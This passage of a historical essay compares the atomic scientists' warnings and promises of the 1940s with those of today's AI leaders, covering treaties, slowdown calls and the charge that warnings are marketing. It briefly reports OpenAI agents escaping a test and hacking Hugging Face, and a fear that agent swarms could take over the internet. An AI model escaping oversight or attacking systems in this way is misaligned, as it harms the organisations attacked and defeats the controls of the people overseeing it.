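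The scientists answered that if there was no defence, a larger stockpile would not save anyone's city. Urey, in his chapter on lost liberties, argued that an arms race would be ruinous even without a war. Their case was reasonable, but it depended on the claim that there was no defence, which most people had not accepted. It also required people to trust Moscow more than they did. By 1950, as Kirkus Reviews (1985) quotes Boyer, "uneasy acquiescence" in staying ahead of the Russians had replaced the alarm of 1945.

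Rabinowitch came to partly agree with the critics. He wrote in the *Bulletin* in 1951 that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had instead frightened many of them into hatred or despair. He may have been too hard on his colleagues. The Canadian spy ring, the Soviet test and the blockade of Berlin would have increased the demand for bombs even if no scientist had spoken in public.

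### Whether scientists knew anything about politics

Elmer Davis, who had headed the government's wartime information office, reviewed *One World or None* under the title "No World, If Necessary". He found the scientists convincing on their own subjects but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". *Science and the Social Order* makes a similar objection more kindly, saying that scientists easily oversimplify social problems their education never required them to study.

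Some eminent scientists agreed. Arthur Compton wanted activists to make clear that they spoke on political matters as citizens, and he complained privately that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters. About two hundred people from universities and research institutions around Los Angeles, Oppenheimer among them, signed a letter as "private citizens" in support of the May-Johnson bill. Compton and Oppenheimer were themselves advising the government on atomic policy, so they seem to have objected mainly to scientists seeking political influence uninvited, rather than to scientists having it.

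Early in 1946, the Los Alamos physicist Robert Wilson answered the critics in *Co-operation or Chaos?* He wrote that scientists had once been no better qualified than anyone else to discuss public questions, but that the question of the bomb had many technical parts, including defence, how soon other countries could build one, and whether inspection could work. He said the movement had tried to confine itself to such subjects, though deeper political problems were "implicit" in them. Los Alamos had given the question of defence to a committee of people from the wartime radar laboratory.

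The movement's technical judgements held up well. Groves had told senators that the Soviet Union would need 20 to 60 years to build a bomb. In *One World or None*, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that any industrial country would need six years, and the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited Moscow in 1945, thought the Russians might need only three. The Soviet Union tested a bomb about three and a half years after Langmuir's estimate. When Truman announced the test, Urey said, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right", a remark that Time printed.

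Their political judgement was weaker. Many of them believed that anyone who learned the facts would reach their conclusions. In September 1946 a United Nations scientific committee, with Soviet members, agreed that it had found no technical reason why control should fail, but the negotiations then deadlocked anyway. In *One World or None* Szilard suggested that the President might ask American scientists to report their own government's secret violations to an international agency, once Congress had changed the Espionage Act. This made sense as a method of inspection, but Congress was very unlikely to agree to it, and Stalin was even less likely to. Davis was therefore right about some of the book's solutions, although he offered none of his own.

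### Money, secrecy and loyalty

Scientists also stood to gain from civilian control. The May-Johnson bill would have let officials decide what physicists could study and publish, whereas scientists could expect milder secrecy rules and government support for basic research in independent laboratories under McMahon's bill. A sceptic could therefore see the campaign as lobbying by a profession that wanted public money without army supervision.

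Wilson replied that scientists had ignored ordinary economic reasons to organise, and had now organised out of "moral responsibility". But the scientists openly disliked secrecy and had suffered from it. Drueding found that opposition to the bill was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the army had kept researchers from discussing their work with one another, and weaker at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had let them talk. This suggests that self-interest, or at least experience, affected how strongly they objected.

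Money explains less of the scientists' disagreement over the army's bill. Oppenheimer and Lawrence, who had run large government laboratories and could expect to do well from official funding, supported it. Oppenheimer wanted Congress to pass it quickly so that physicists could get back to work. The opponents were mostly young researchers who had more to lose by offending the government. Scientists at Chicago who later accepted Navy contracts found that military money could come with a good deal of freedom.

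Opponents in Congress more often attacked the scientists' loyalty. In July 1946, Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to delay McMahon's bill by announcing an investigation of subversive activities at Oak Ridge. Condon later faced the House Committee on Un-American Activities. The committee never established any wrongdoing, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. By the end of the decade, the movement's organisations were telling members to label their political opinions as separate from scientific facts, much as Compton had wanted.

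### Guilt and complicity

In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said that in "some sort of crude sense" the physicists had known sin, and that "this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Time took this as a frank admission of science's guilty conscience. In 1965 Oppenheimer explained that he had meant, more narrowly, the sin of pride, because the physicists had thought they knew what was good for man. Oppenheimer, who had advised three presidents, was making a criticism close to Davis's complaint about competence.

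Guilt probably motivated some scientists, but it does not explain the movement very well. Einstein had not worked on the bomb. Oppenheimer, who talked about sin, kept his distance from the movement and had tried to quiet its protests against the May-Johnson bill. In any case, Urey's reasons for speaking had no bearing on whether the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

Some critics made the more serious charge that the scientists now warning about the bomb had built it. Dwight Macdonald, who edited the small radical magazine *politics*, wrote in 1945 that the scientists who developed the bomb shared moral responsibility for it with the leaders who used it. He admired scientists who had refused to take part. In March 1946 the social critic Lewis Mumford wrote that madmen were governing the country, and he counted scientists among them, along with generals, senators and the President. He wanted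 the government to stop making bombs at once.

Urey attracted similar criticism. In *Are Scientists Inhuman?*, the British writer Harold Walsby, using the pen name Spencer-Bragg, quoted Urey's line about frightened men and described a common feeling that scientists and politicians had worked together in secret, led the public to the brink and then handed it the problem. *An open letter to Dr. Urey* (1946) rejected the choice Urey had offered between world conquest, stockpiling bombs and international control, and called on scientists to redeem themselves by spreading "genuine hope".

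The scientists usually answered that they had feared a German bomb. They "had no choice, or we thought we had no choice", in the words of an American Institute of Physics exhibit on fission. Wilson added that he and his colleagues had wanted to free the world from fear of aggressive nations, and had never intended to give the United States "a great club". Fear of a German bomb is a better defence of starting the work than of finishing it, since Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had no serious bomb project, but very few people followed him.

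Rabinowitch, Simpson and a colleague answered the charge in *Life* in October 1945 by arguing that scientists had "the responsibility of warning and advising" mankind because they had helped it to take this step. A person who has made something dangerous does have a particular duty to warn others, and may also know the most about it. Macdonald could accept all of that and still think the scientists should have refused to build the bomb.

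### Lilienthal's change of mind

The promises met much less organised criticism in the 1940s, and their most thorough critic was later Lilienthal, who had made some of them himself. In *On the Future of Atomic Energy*, published in October 1946, he called atomic energy "one of the most magnificent discoveries of all time" (Lilienthal, 1946). In March 1950 he was still asking for faith that mankind had not received knowledge of the atom in order to destroy itself. Afterwards he worked mainly in international development and said much less about the atom.

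In *Change, Hope and the Bomb*, Lilienthal (1963) concluded that he and others had been mainly wrong about the atom's place in modern life. He said people had felt that so terrible a weapon had to have an important peaceful use, and that he had shared this belief and tried to spread it while in office. Kirkus Reviews called his chapter on the peaceful atom perhaps the most disturbing in the book, because he described the programme as impractical and said its promoters had failed to recognise the dangers. Lilienthal also criticised the habit of treating scientists as all-knowing, and proposed giving much of the AEC's work to other agencies.

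Lilienthal's explanation is close to Boyer's view that atomic utopias made the fear easier to bear, and it has some authority because he was describing himself. But he was writing long after the event, and neither explanation can account for promises people made before there was a bomb. Lilienthal's explanation best fits officials like him, who were responsible for the bombs and wanted to be doing something better.

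His pessimism about power was also badly timed. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor for Oyster Creek because it expected the electricity to cost less than coal power. Other companies followed, and atomic power grew quickly for the next two decades.

### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg told senators in 1945 that atomic power could cure as well as kill, and he spent his career trying to prove it. He worked at the wartime Chicago laboratory, held patents on several kinds of reactor and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973. In a December 1971 lecture for the centenary of Rutherford's birth, which *Science* published the following July, he said that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, a reference to the legendary scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge and power.

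Weinberg (1996), in *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, a Japanese translation of his later sequel, restated the terms of the bargain. The scientists offered an inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder reactor and, in the meantime, ordinary reactors that made cheaper power than fossil fuels. If handled properly, these plants would release almost nothing except heat and traces of radioactivity. In return, society would have to watch over them much more vigilantly, and keep its institutions going much longer, than it was used to.

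The difficulty over time comes from the waste as well as the reactors. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years:

share left after 240,000 years: (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent

No government has lasted even a tenth of one half-life. Burying the waste in stable rock would reduce the need for guards, but someone would still have to run the reactors safely for as long as people wanted the power.

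Weinberg thought the bargain worth making, although Faust's ends badly in most versions of the story. Franck's committee and Szilard had said that atomic power would be safe only when war was no longer a threat, but Weinberg described a burden that would remain even in a peaceful world. Many people in the nuclear industry disliked the comparison with Faust. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the committee overseeing the AEC, told Weinberg that if he was worried about the safety of reactors, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post at Oak Ridge soon afterwards.

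Weinberg later took back some of his promises too. In 1967 he had told an IAEA conference in Vienna to expect extremely cheap atomic energy, basing this on the price of the Oyster Creek reactor, a little over $100 per kilowatt of capacity. Ten years later he wished he could unsay it and admitted that he and his colleagues had been "too euphoric". He also admitted that disappointment with their predictions had weakened public confidence in them, but he was not prepared to give up.

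In old age he even defended "too cheap to meter". In *New Life for Nuclear Power*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that reactors might last almost indefinitely, and that their electricity would be very cheap once the owners had paid off the construction costs. For a 1950s atomic station with free fuel, that would cut the cost of a kilowatt-hour from six mills to about one. He acknowledged that one generation would pay for the plant and the next would get most of the benefit, which is unattractive to investors.

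### Few charges of contradiction

Contemporaries mostly attacked the warnings and the promises separately. Davis, Groves and Thomas attacked the people who gave the warnings, and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating attacked Strauss's promise. Holifield objected to Weinberg's doubts but not to his promises. Lilienthal attacked the prophets of doom in 1950 and the peaceful atom in 1963. When critics accused a scientist of inconsistency, as Walsby accused Urey's profession, they usually meant that he had built the bomb and then warned against it. They did not object that he had also promised benefits.

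People could warn of catastrophe and promise plenty together without much challenge. Time's article on Oppenheimer and sin also reported his belief that science would keep producing things to improve health and ease labour, along with "a host of instruments of destruction". The magazine compared this to Pandora's chest, which held treasures as well as "imps of death", and did not suggest that he was contradicting himself.

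The editor Norman Cousins had gone further in an August 1945 essay, which he also turned into a book. Together they reached millions of readers. According to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*, he argued that scarcity caused most wars, that people could now end scarcity, and that they might become extinct if they failed to cooperate. His call for a world government was controversial, but there seems to have been little controversy over his combining a warning of extinction with a promise of plenty.

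One reason is that the two claims are compatible, as most readers could see. Another is that the people who gave the gravest warnings often promised little, which gave critics little to attack. The movement's members complained that the May-Johnson bill neglected peaceful uses. They wanted the benefits and regarded the arms race as the obstacle to them. Fermi said in 1952 that during the war he and his colleagues had hoped the emphasis would shift to peaceful aims afterward, but that the end of the war "really has not brought peace".

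Macdonald came closest to attacking the combination of warnings and promises. In 1945 he mocked the official platitude that atomic energy could be a force for good or for evil, and that people only had to choose the good. He thought this was mistaken because the bomb was a natural product of the kind of society that had built it, and the same society would run the power stations. He was criticizing a way of thinking that officials, scientists and newspapers shared, so he did not need to accuse any one of them of self-contradiction.

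Few people read *politics*, and nobody in power needed to answer it. Farrell (1995), in *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War*, argues that government, the armed forces and leading scientists had settled the terms for discussing the bomb before the public knew it existed, without consulting anarchists or clergymen. This helps to explain why Macdonald's objection stayed on the margins, though Oppenheimer raised a version of it. In an address of November 1945, printed the next year, he said that the physicists had made "an evil thing" and so reopened the question of whether science is good for man, which he thought scientists had to answer with a yes.

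## Parallels with AI leaders' warnings and promises

Hardly anyone in the 1940s accused the atomic scientists of contradicting themselves when they warned of nuclear catastrophe and promised abundance. Today's AI leaders, the heads and senior scientists of the companies building the most capable AI systems, also make both kinds of claims about AI, but people are much more suspicious of them. Several of these leaders compare AI to nuclear technology.

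### What AI leaders say

Dario Amodei, who started out as a biologist, heads the AI company Anthropic. He has written one long essay on the promise of AI and another on the danger. The promise came first, in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies. Within five to ten years of its arrival, he thought, it might cure most mental illness. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was economic growth of 20 per cent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. (From his starting figure of $2,000 a head, it would take about ten.)

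In January 2026, Amodei asked in *The Adolescence of Technology* what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million AI geniuses appeared around 2027. He warned that the AI might pursue its own aims, that terrorists might use it to make biological weapons, and that a government or company might use it to seize power. It might also put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the harm. He said that disaster was not inevitable and that the odds were good if people acted carefully, and he saw "a hugely better world on the other side".

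In 2025 Amodei also gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this includes severe job losses and dangerous misuse as well as loss of human control, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2023 he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Altman mentioned safety fairly briefly in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

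By September 2026 Altman sounded more worried. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that companies would have to slow their releases while their controls caught up. On 30 November he asked for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) could surpass humans. The same day he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

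Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, also signed the 2023 statement. That autumn he said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In April 2025 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in a decade or so.

The atomic scientists who gave the gravest warnings usually promised the least. Amodei, by contrast, promises as much as Strauss did and warns nearly as gravely as Szilard. His 25 per cent estimate has no firmer basis than Szilard's one chance in ten of a lasting peace. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

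### Their own atomic comparisons

Altman has told the *New York Times* that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, and has compared OpenAI's ambition to the Manhattan Project's. His most practical comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports that he repeated the comparison at a 2026 summit in India. Hassabis has proposed a similar agency and a shared international laboratory.

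They have in mind the inspectorate that the IAEA later became. The IAEA had no working inspections in its first years, and a new agency for AI might start just as weakly.

Altman also borrowed the most famous atomic promise. "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", he wrote near the end of his essay. He reasoned that once robots build the datacentres, the cost of intelligence should fall almost to the cost of the electricity. He put the electricity for an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. If a kilowatt-hour costs ten cents, then

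0.00034 kilowatt-hours × 10 cents = 0.0034 cents

or nearly 300 queries for a cent. Strauss's forecast failed because free fuel does nothing to the cost of building the power station. Altman at least saw that problem, but he solved it with robots that nobody has built yet. Cheap answers may also lead people to ask for much more, such as an agent that works for a week, and AI companies already charge many customers by the amount of text their systems process.

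Amodei's comparisons are mostly about rivals. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In the earlier essay, he named nuclear power as a technology that regulation or misplaced fear had held back. This may be partly right about later decades, when stricter rules made reactors more expensive. It does not explain why the AEC's advisers expected so little from nuclear power in 1948, when there was almost no regulation and the public was hearing mostly good news.

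### Benefits on condition that people manage the danger

Franck's committee wrote in 1945 that power and radioisotopes would follow once nations had made atomic war impossible. Altman likewise said that AI developers must first solve alignment, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want in the long term, and should then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. Amodei called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally good future.

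The parallel is close, but the atomic scientists' promise depended on governments making peace, which was beyond the scientists' power. AI leaders can do much of what their own promise depends on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". If he is right, he has better grounds for his promise than Szilard had, and would deserve more of the blame if it failed.

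The atomic version of the argument relied on the weak assumption that nobody would develop the benefits until it was safe. Amodei avoided this mistake in 2024, when he wrote that market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway and gave this as a reason to spend his own time on the risks. AI companies already sell their systems to anyone who will pay, just as Oak Ridge shipped radioisotopes without waiting for a treaty. The condition that safety must come first therefore applies only to future systems, which the people who state it are still working to build.

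AI leaders also find waiting harder to accept. Franck's committee was willing to do without atomic electricity, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats delay as a loss of lives. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He asks companies to slow down rather than stop, and thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's own first steps were much smaller. Landymore reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

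The older position still has supporters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty under which nobody could build superintelligence until it was safe. The paper accepts that the United States would lose its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer, and it justifies the ban by the danger alone. The Chicago scientists who wanted a moratorium on large reactors reasoned much the same way.

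### Benefits as the reason to join

In 1946 Lilienthal's board offered atomic plenty as a reason to accept international control. Amodei proposed something similar in 2024, which he called an "entente strategy":

1. A coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI by securing its supply of chips, expanding quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick.
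3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to any country that supports its strategy.
4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too do better by giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

Amodei thought his coalition strategy was "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'". The comparison is apt because his plan, like Eisenhower's and unlike that of Lilienthal's board, would have the coalition keep its own advantage and share only the products. But Atoms for Peace is a mixed recommendation for the strategy, since it did nothing to slow the growth of the Soviet arsenal and helped India build a bomb.

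The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe developed the idea in a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits widely, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Countries without leading AI companies would have something to gain by accepting the rules.

This incentive is stronger than the atomic one in one respect, because governments can see AI working now, whereas useful atomic power was still a distant prospect in 1946. But they can also get AI without joining anything. Axios notes that Chinese and American companies offer some powerful models free. A benefit-sharing club for AI could therefore attract as few takers as the IAEA's fuel did, unless its members held back something outsiders really wanted.

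A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI comes closer to the 1946 plan. It proposes that the United States and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both get transformative AI at the same time and neither can use it to dominate the other. As in Lilienthal's plan, the joint work would itself be the means of control. The arrangement would need the trust that was missing in 1946, since each government would have to believe that the other had no better laboratory hidden.

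Some critics think Amodei's coalition is too narrow. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale he describes call for a United Nations process on verification, with designs borrowed from arms control. By November 2026 Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He has reasons for both, but Chinese officials may doubt a partner that is trying to keep them behind, much as Soviet officials doubted Baruch.

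Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan partly to find lessons for technologies such as AI. They concluded that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also found that secrecy can do harm, that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is easy to manipulate, that technical experts need political skill, and that most of the policymakers they studied improvised without a clear plan.

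Their warning about shallow support applies to the autumn 2026 call for an AI slowdown. Amodei published the call on a Saturday in September, and by Monday *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had backed it. Official enthusiasm for international control of atomic energy faded within a year of Truman's declaration.

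Time may also be shorter. The IAEA was established three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The online essay *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expresses doubt that treaties can keep up and predicts that coordination on AI will look "more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than the NPT" (the Non-Proliferation Treaty).

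### A rival's progress as the reason to continue

Scientists on the Manhattan Project said they had feared a German bomb, and Teller later pointed to Soviet bombs. AI leaders have rivals in both other companies and other countries. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He concluded that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable".

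Eight months later he called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a more capable swarm might behave. Competition with China had earlier limited what he was willing to propose. That competition continued, but he was willing to go further once he thought the danger was closer. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

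OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the argument more cautiously. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published his warning around the same weekend that OpenAI explained how it was using AI to speed up its research.

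The atomic record suggests two checks on this reasoning. One is whether people change course when the rival falls behind. Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany surrendered. Amodei has a better answer than the bomb-builders had, because he argued that a lead of a few years over China would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. By his own account, China was already several years behind in producing advanced chips, so there should have been some buffer even in January.

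The argument also affects how the rival acts. Franck's committee warned that a country afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. A Chinese official who reads that the democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" has a reason to speed up China's work, which then gives the American companies a reason to continue theirs. The argument therefore helps to produce the race it describes, although China would probably compete anyway because of the money and power at stake.

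The argument for keeping up with a rival country also applies to more work than it did in the 1940s. Soviet progress was a reason to make bombs, but nobody needed it to justify selling radioisotopes to hospitals. An AI company can cite Chinese progress as a reason to build the same models it sells to customers.

### Warnings read as marketing

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

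According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a "calculated dose of fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning while other researchers backed it.

Richard Seymour developed the charge the following week in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, claims more mildly that the warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Anthropic had given such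 critics material that July with a commercial about asking "hard questions", which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to a company. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

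If the warnings were mainly marketing, people who work for AI companies should give higher figures than people who do not. The published estimates do not follow that pattern:

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99 per cent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80 per cent that AI kills everyone |
| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 25 per cent that things go "really, really badly" |
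| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10 to 20 per cent for extinction |
| Elon Musk | Runs an AI company | Up to 20 per cent |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | Over 10 per cent for extinction within a decade |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

The figures measure different things, and people who left a company because they were frightened will naturally give high ones, so the survey is better evidence. Alexander also slightly overstates how independent his witnesses are. He says Hinton had no tie to a major AI company, but Hinton had just left Google. Another of his examples, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI in 2021 and has since joined its board.

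Even so, he has shown fairly convincingly that AI leaders did not invent the danger to sell shares. Serazio's point still holds, because a sincere warning can also impress investors. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does, and it could just as well put them off. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggests that Hubinger's post might complicate the share sale. In 2024 Amodei was instead wary of making promises, saying he had avoided talking much about the benefits of AI because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

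The atomic scientists faced a weaker form of this charge, but they had no financial stake in the bomb. AI leaders have far more to gain, which is a good reason to check their claims against those of people with less at stake. Knowing their interests doesn't help much in guessing whether they overstate or understate the dangers, since a company can also profit from reassuring its customers. LeCun, who is not worried, has a financial interest too, as he runs a company worth $3 billion.

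Coxon thinks the bias is mostly towards reassurance. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in posts quoted by The Washington Times. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that among AI developers' staff, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares by leaving, so it is hard to see a financial motive for his claims.

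## Where the atomic precedent fails for AI

Szilard and Hubinger both warned that a technology they had helped develop could kill enormous numbers of people. But the two technologies may still be very different, and several arms control specialists think comparing AI with atomic energy does more harm than good.

### The debate over the nuclear analogy

People who write about governing AI often borrow from atomic history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes nuclear models as dominant, particularly in proposals on global catastrophe and international security. Some writers want an agency like the IAEA, and others want a new Manhattan Project. Altman has encouraged the comparison, calling it "a great analogy" when Senator Peter Welch told him that building AI should require a licence, as building a nuclear reactor does.

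The Peace Research Center Prague distinguishes two ways of comparing AI to nuclear technology. Some people mean that humanity has again discovered an immense force that it can use for good or ill. Others mean that nuclear regulators, inspections and partnerships offer practical lessons. These lessons do not depend on the grander claim, since a government could license AI systems as it licenses reactors even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

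Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, object that the parallel is distorting the debate about regulation. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. An article in the magazine that Rabinowitch helped to start (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) calls the differences more significant than the similarities, and suggests that policymakers also study cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

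Defenders of the analogy concede much of this. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* acknowledges the argument that nobody can copy nuclear governance exactly, but recommends adapting its norms, institutions and verification methods. The two sides disagree about how much the differences between the technologies matter, and that depends on what the comparison is for.

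### Benefits that arrive before the worst harms

In August 1945 everyone knew the bomb worked, but the first atomic electricity was still six years away. With AI, some of the benefits have come first.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it.

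AI's use in breast screening is a more practical example. About 106,000 Swedish women took part in a randomised trial, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance.

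Human extinction, the worst harm that AI leaders warn about, has no precedent, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. People who warn of it are therefore in a weaker position than the atomic scientists were. Morrison could describe a bomb falling on New York because he had walked through Hiroshima, but Hubinger can offer only an argument and a percentage. His audience may also already find AI helpful at work.

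The contrast is only partial, because AI's largest promised benefits are also predictions. A better screening test is a real gain, comparable to iodine-131 for an overactive thyroid, but it falls far short of Amodei's hopes for mental illness or economic growth in Africa. The proof has taught mathematicians little so far. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would run to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge released no paper explaining it in ordinary language.

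The proof may also be evidence about the danger of AI. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, compared Alpöge's announcement to a private company announcing it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Such uranium makes a very poor bomb, but enriching it that far takes about 85 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is good weapons material. In Yudkowsky's view, the ability that produced the proof is most of what a dangerous system would need. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be entirely wrong, because a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

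### Companies in place of a state monopoly

Until 1954 the American government owned all the country's reactors and fissile material. The scientists who advised it earned salaries or fees, and Oppenheimer would not have been richer if atomic power had arrived early.

AI leaders run companies with investors and very large sales. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were running at $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By September, Anthropic's sales alone were running at about $65 billion a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumed unusually fast progress, had projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company by then.

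The benefits and the danger are connected differently in AI. In the 1940s the weapons programme paid for the reactor at Oak Ridge, and the isotopes were a by-product. In an AI company, the useful products bring in money for building more powerful systems. An accountant who subscribes for help with spreadsheets helps finance the models that Altman and Amodei find alarming. Such customers have some influence, because an AI company could not carry on for long without them, whereas the AEC could have continued making bombs even if every hospital had stopped ordering its isotopes.

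The people who made the atomic promises had interests of their own. Strauss ran an agency that needed money from Congress, and the Livermore laboratory wanted to go on testing. The government's monopoly also let it hide facts people needed to judge its claims, such as the number of bombs. By contrast, anyone can pay to try an AI model. Private ownership gives people more reason to doubt AI leaders' promises but also makes those promises easier to check, at least for released models.

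### Who can hold back

For a short time the atomic scientists had some power to stop. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to keep papers on fission out of their journals. But by the time most of them spoke in public, they had handed over the weapon and could only advise, lobby or resign. Oppenheimer's committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled it.

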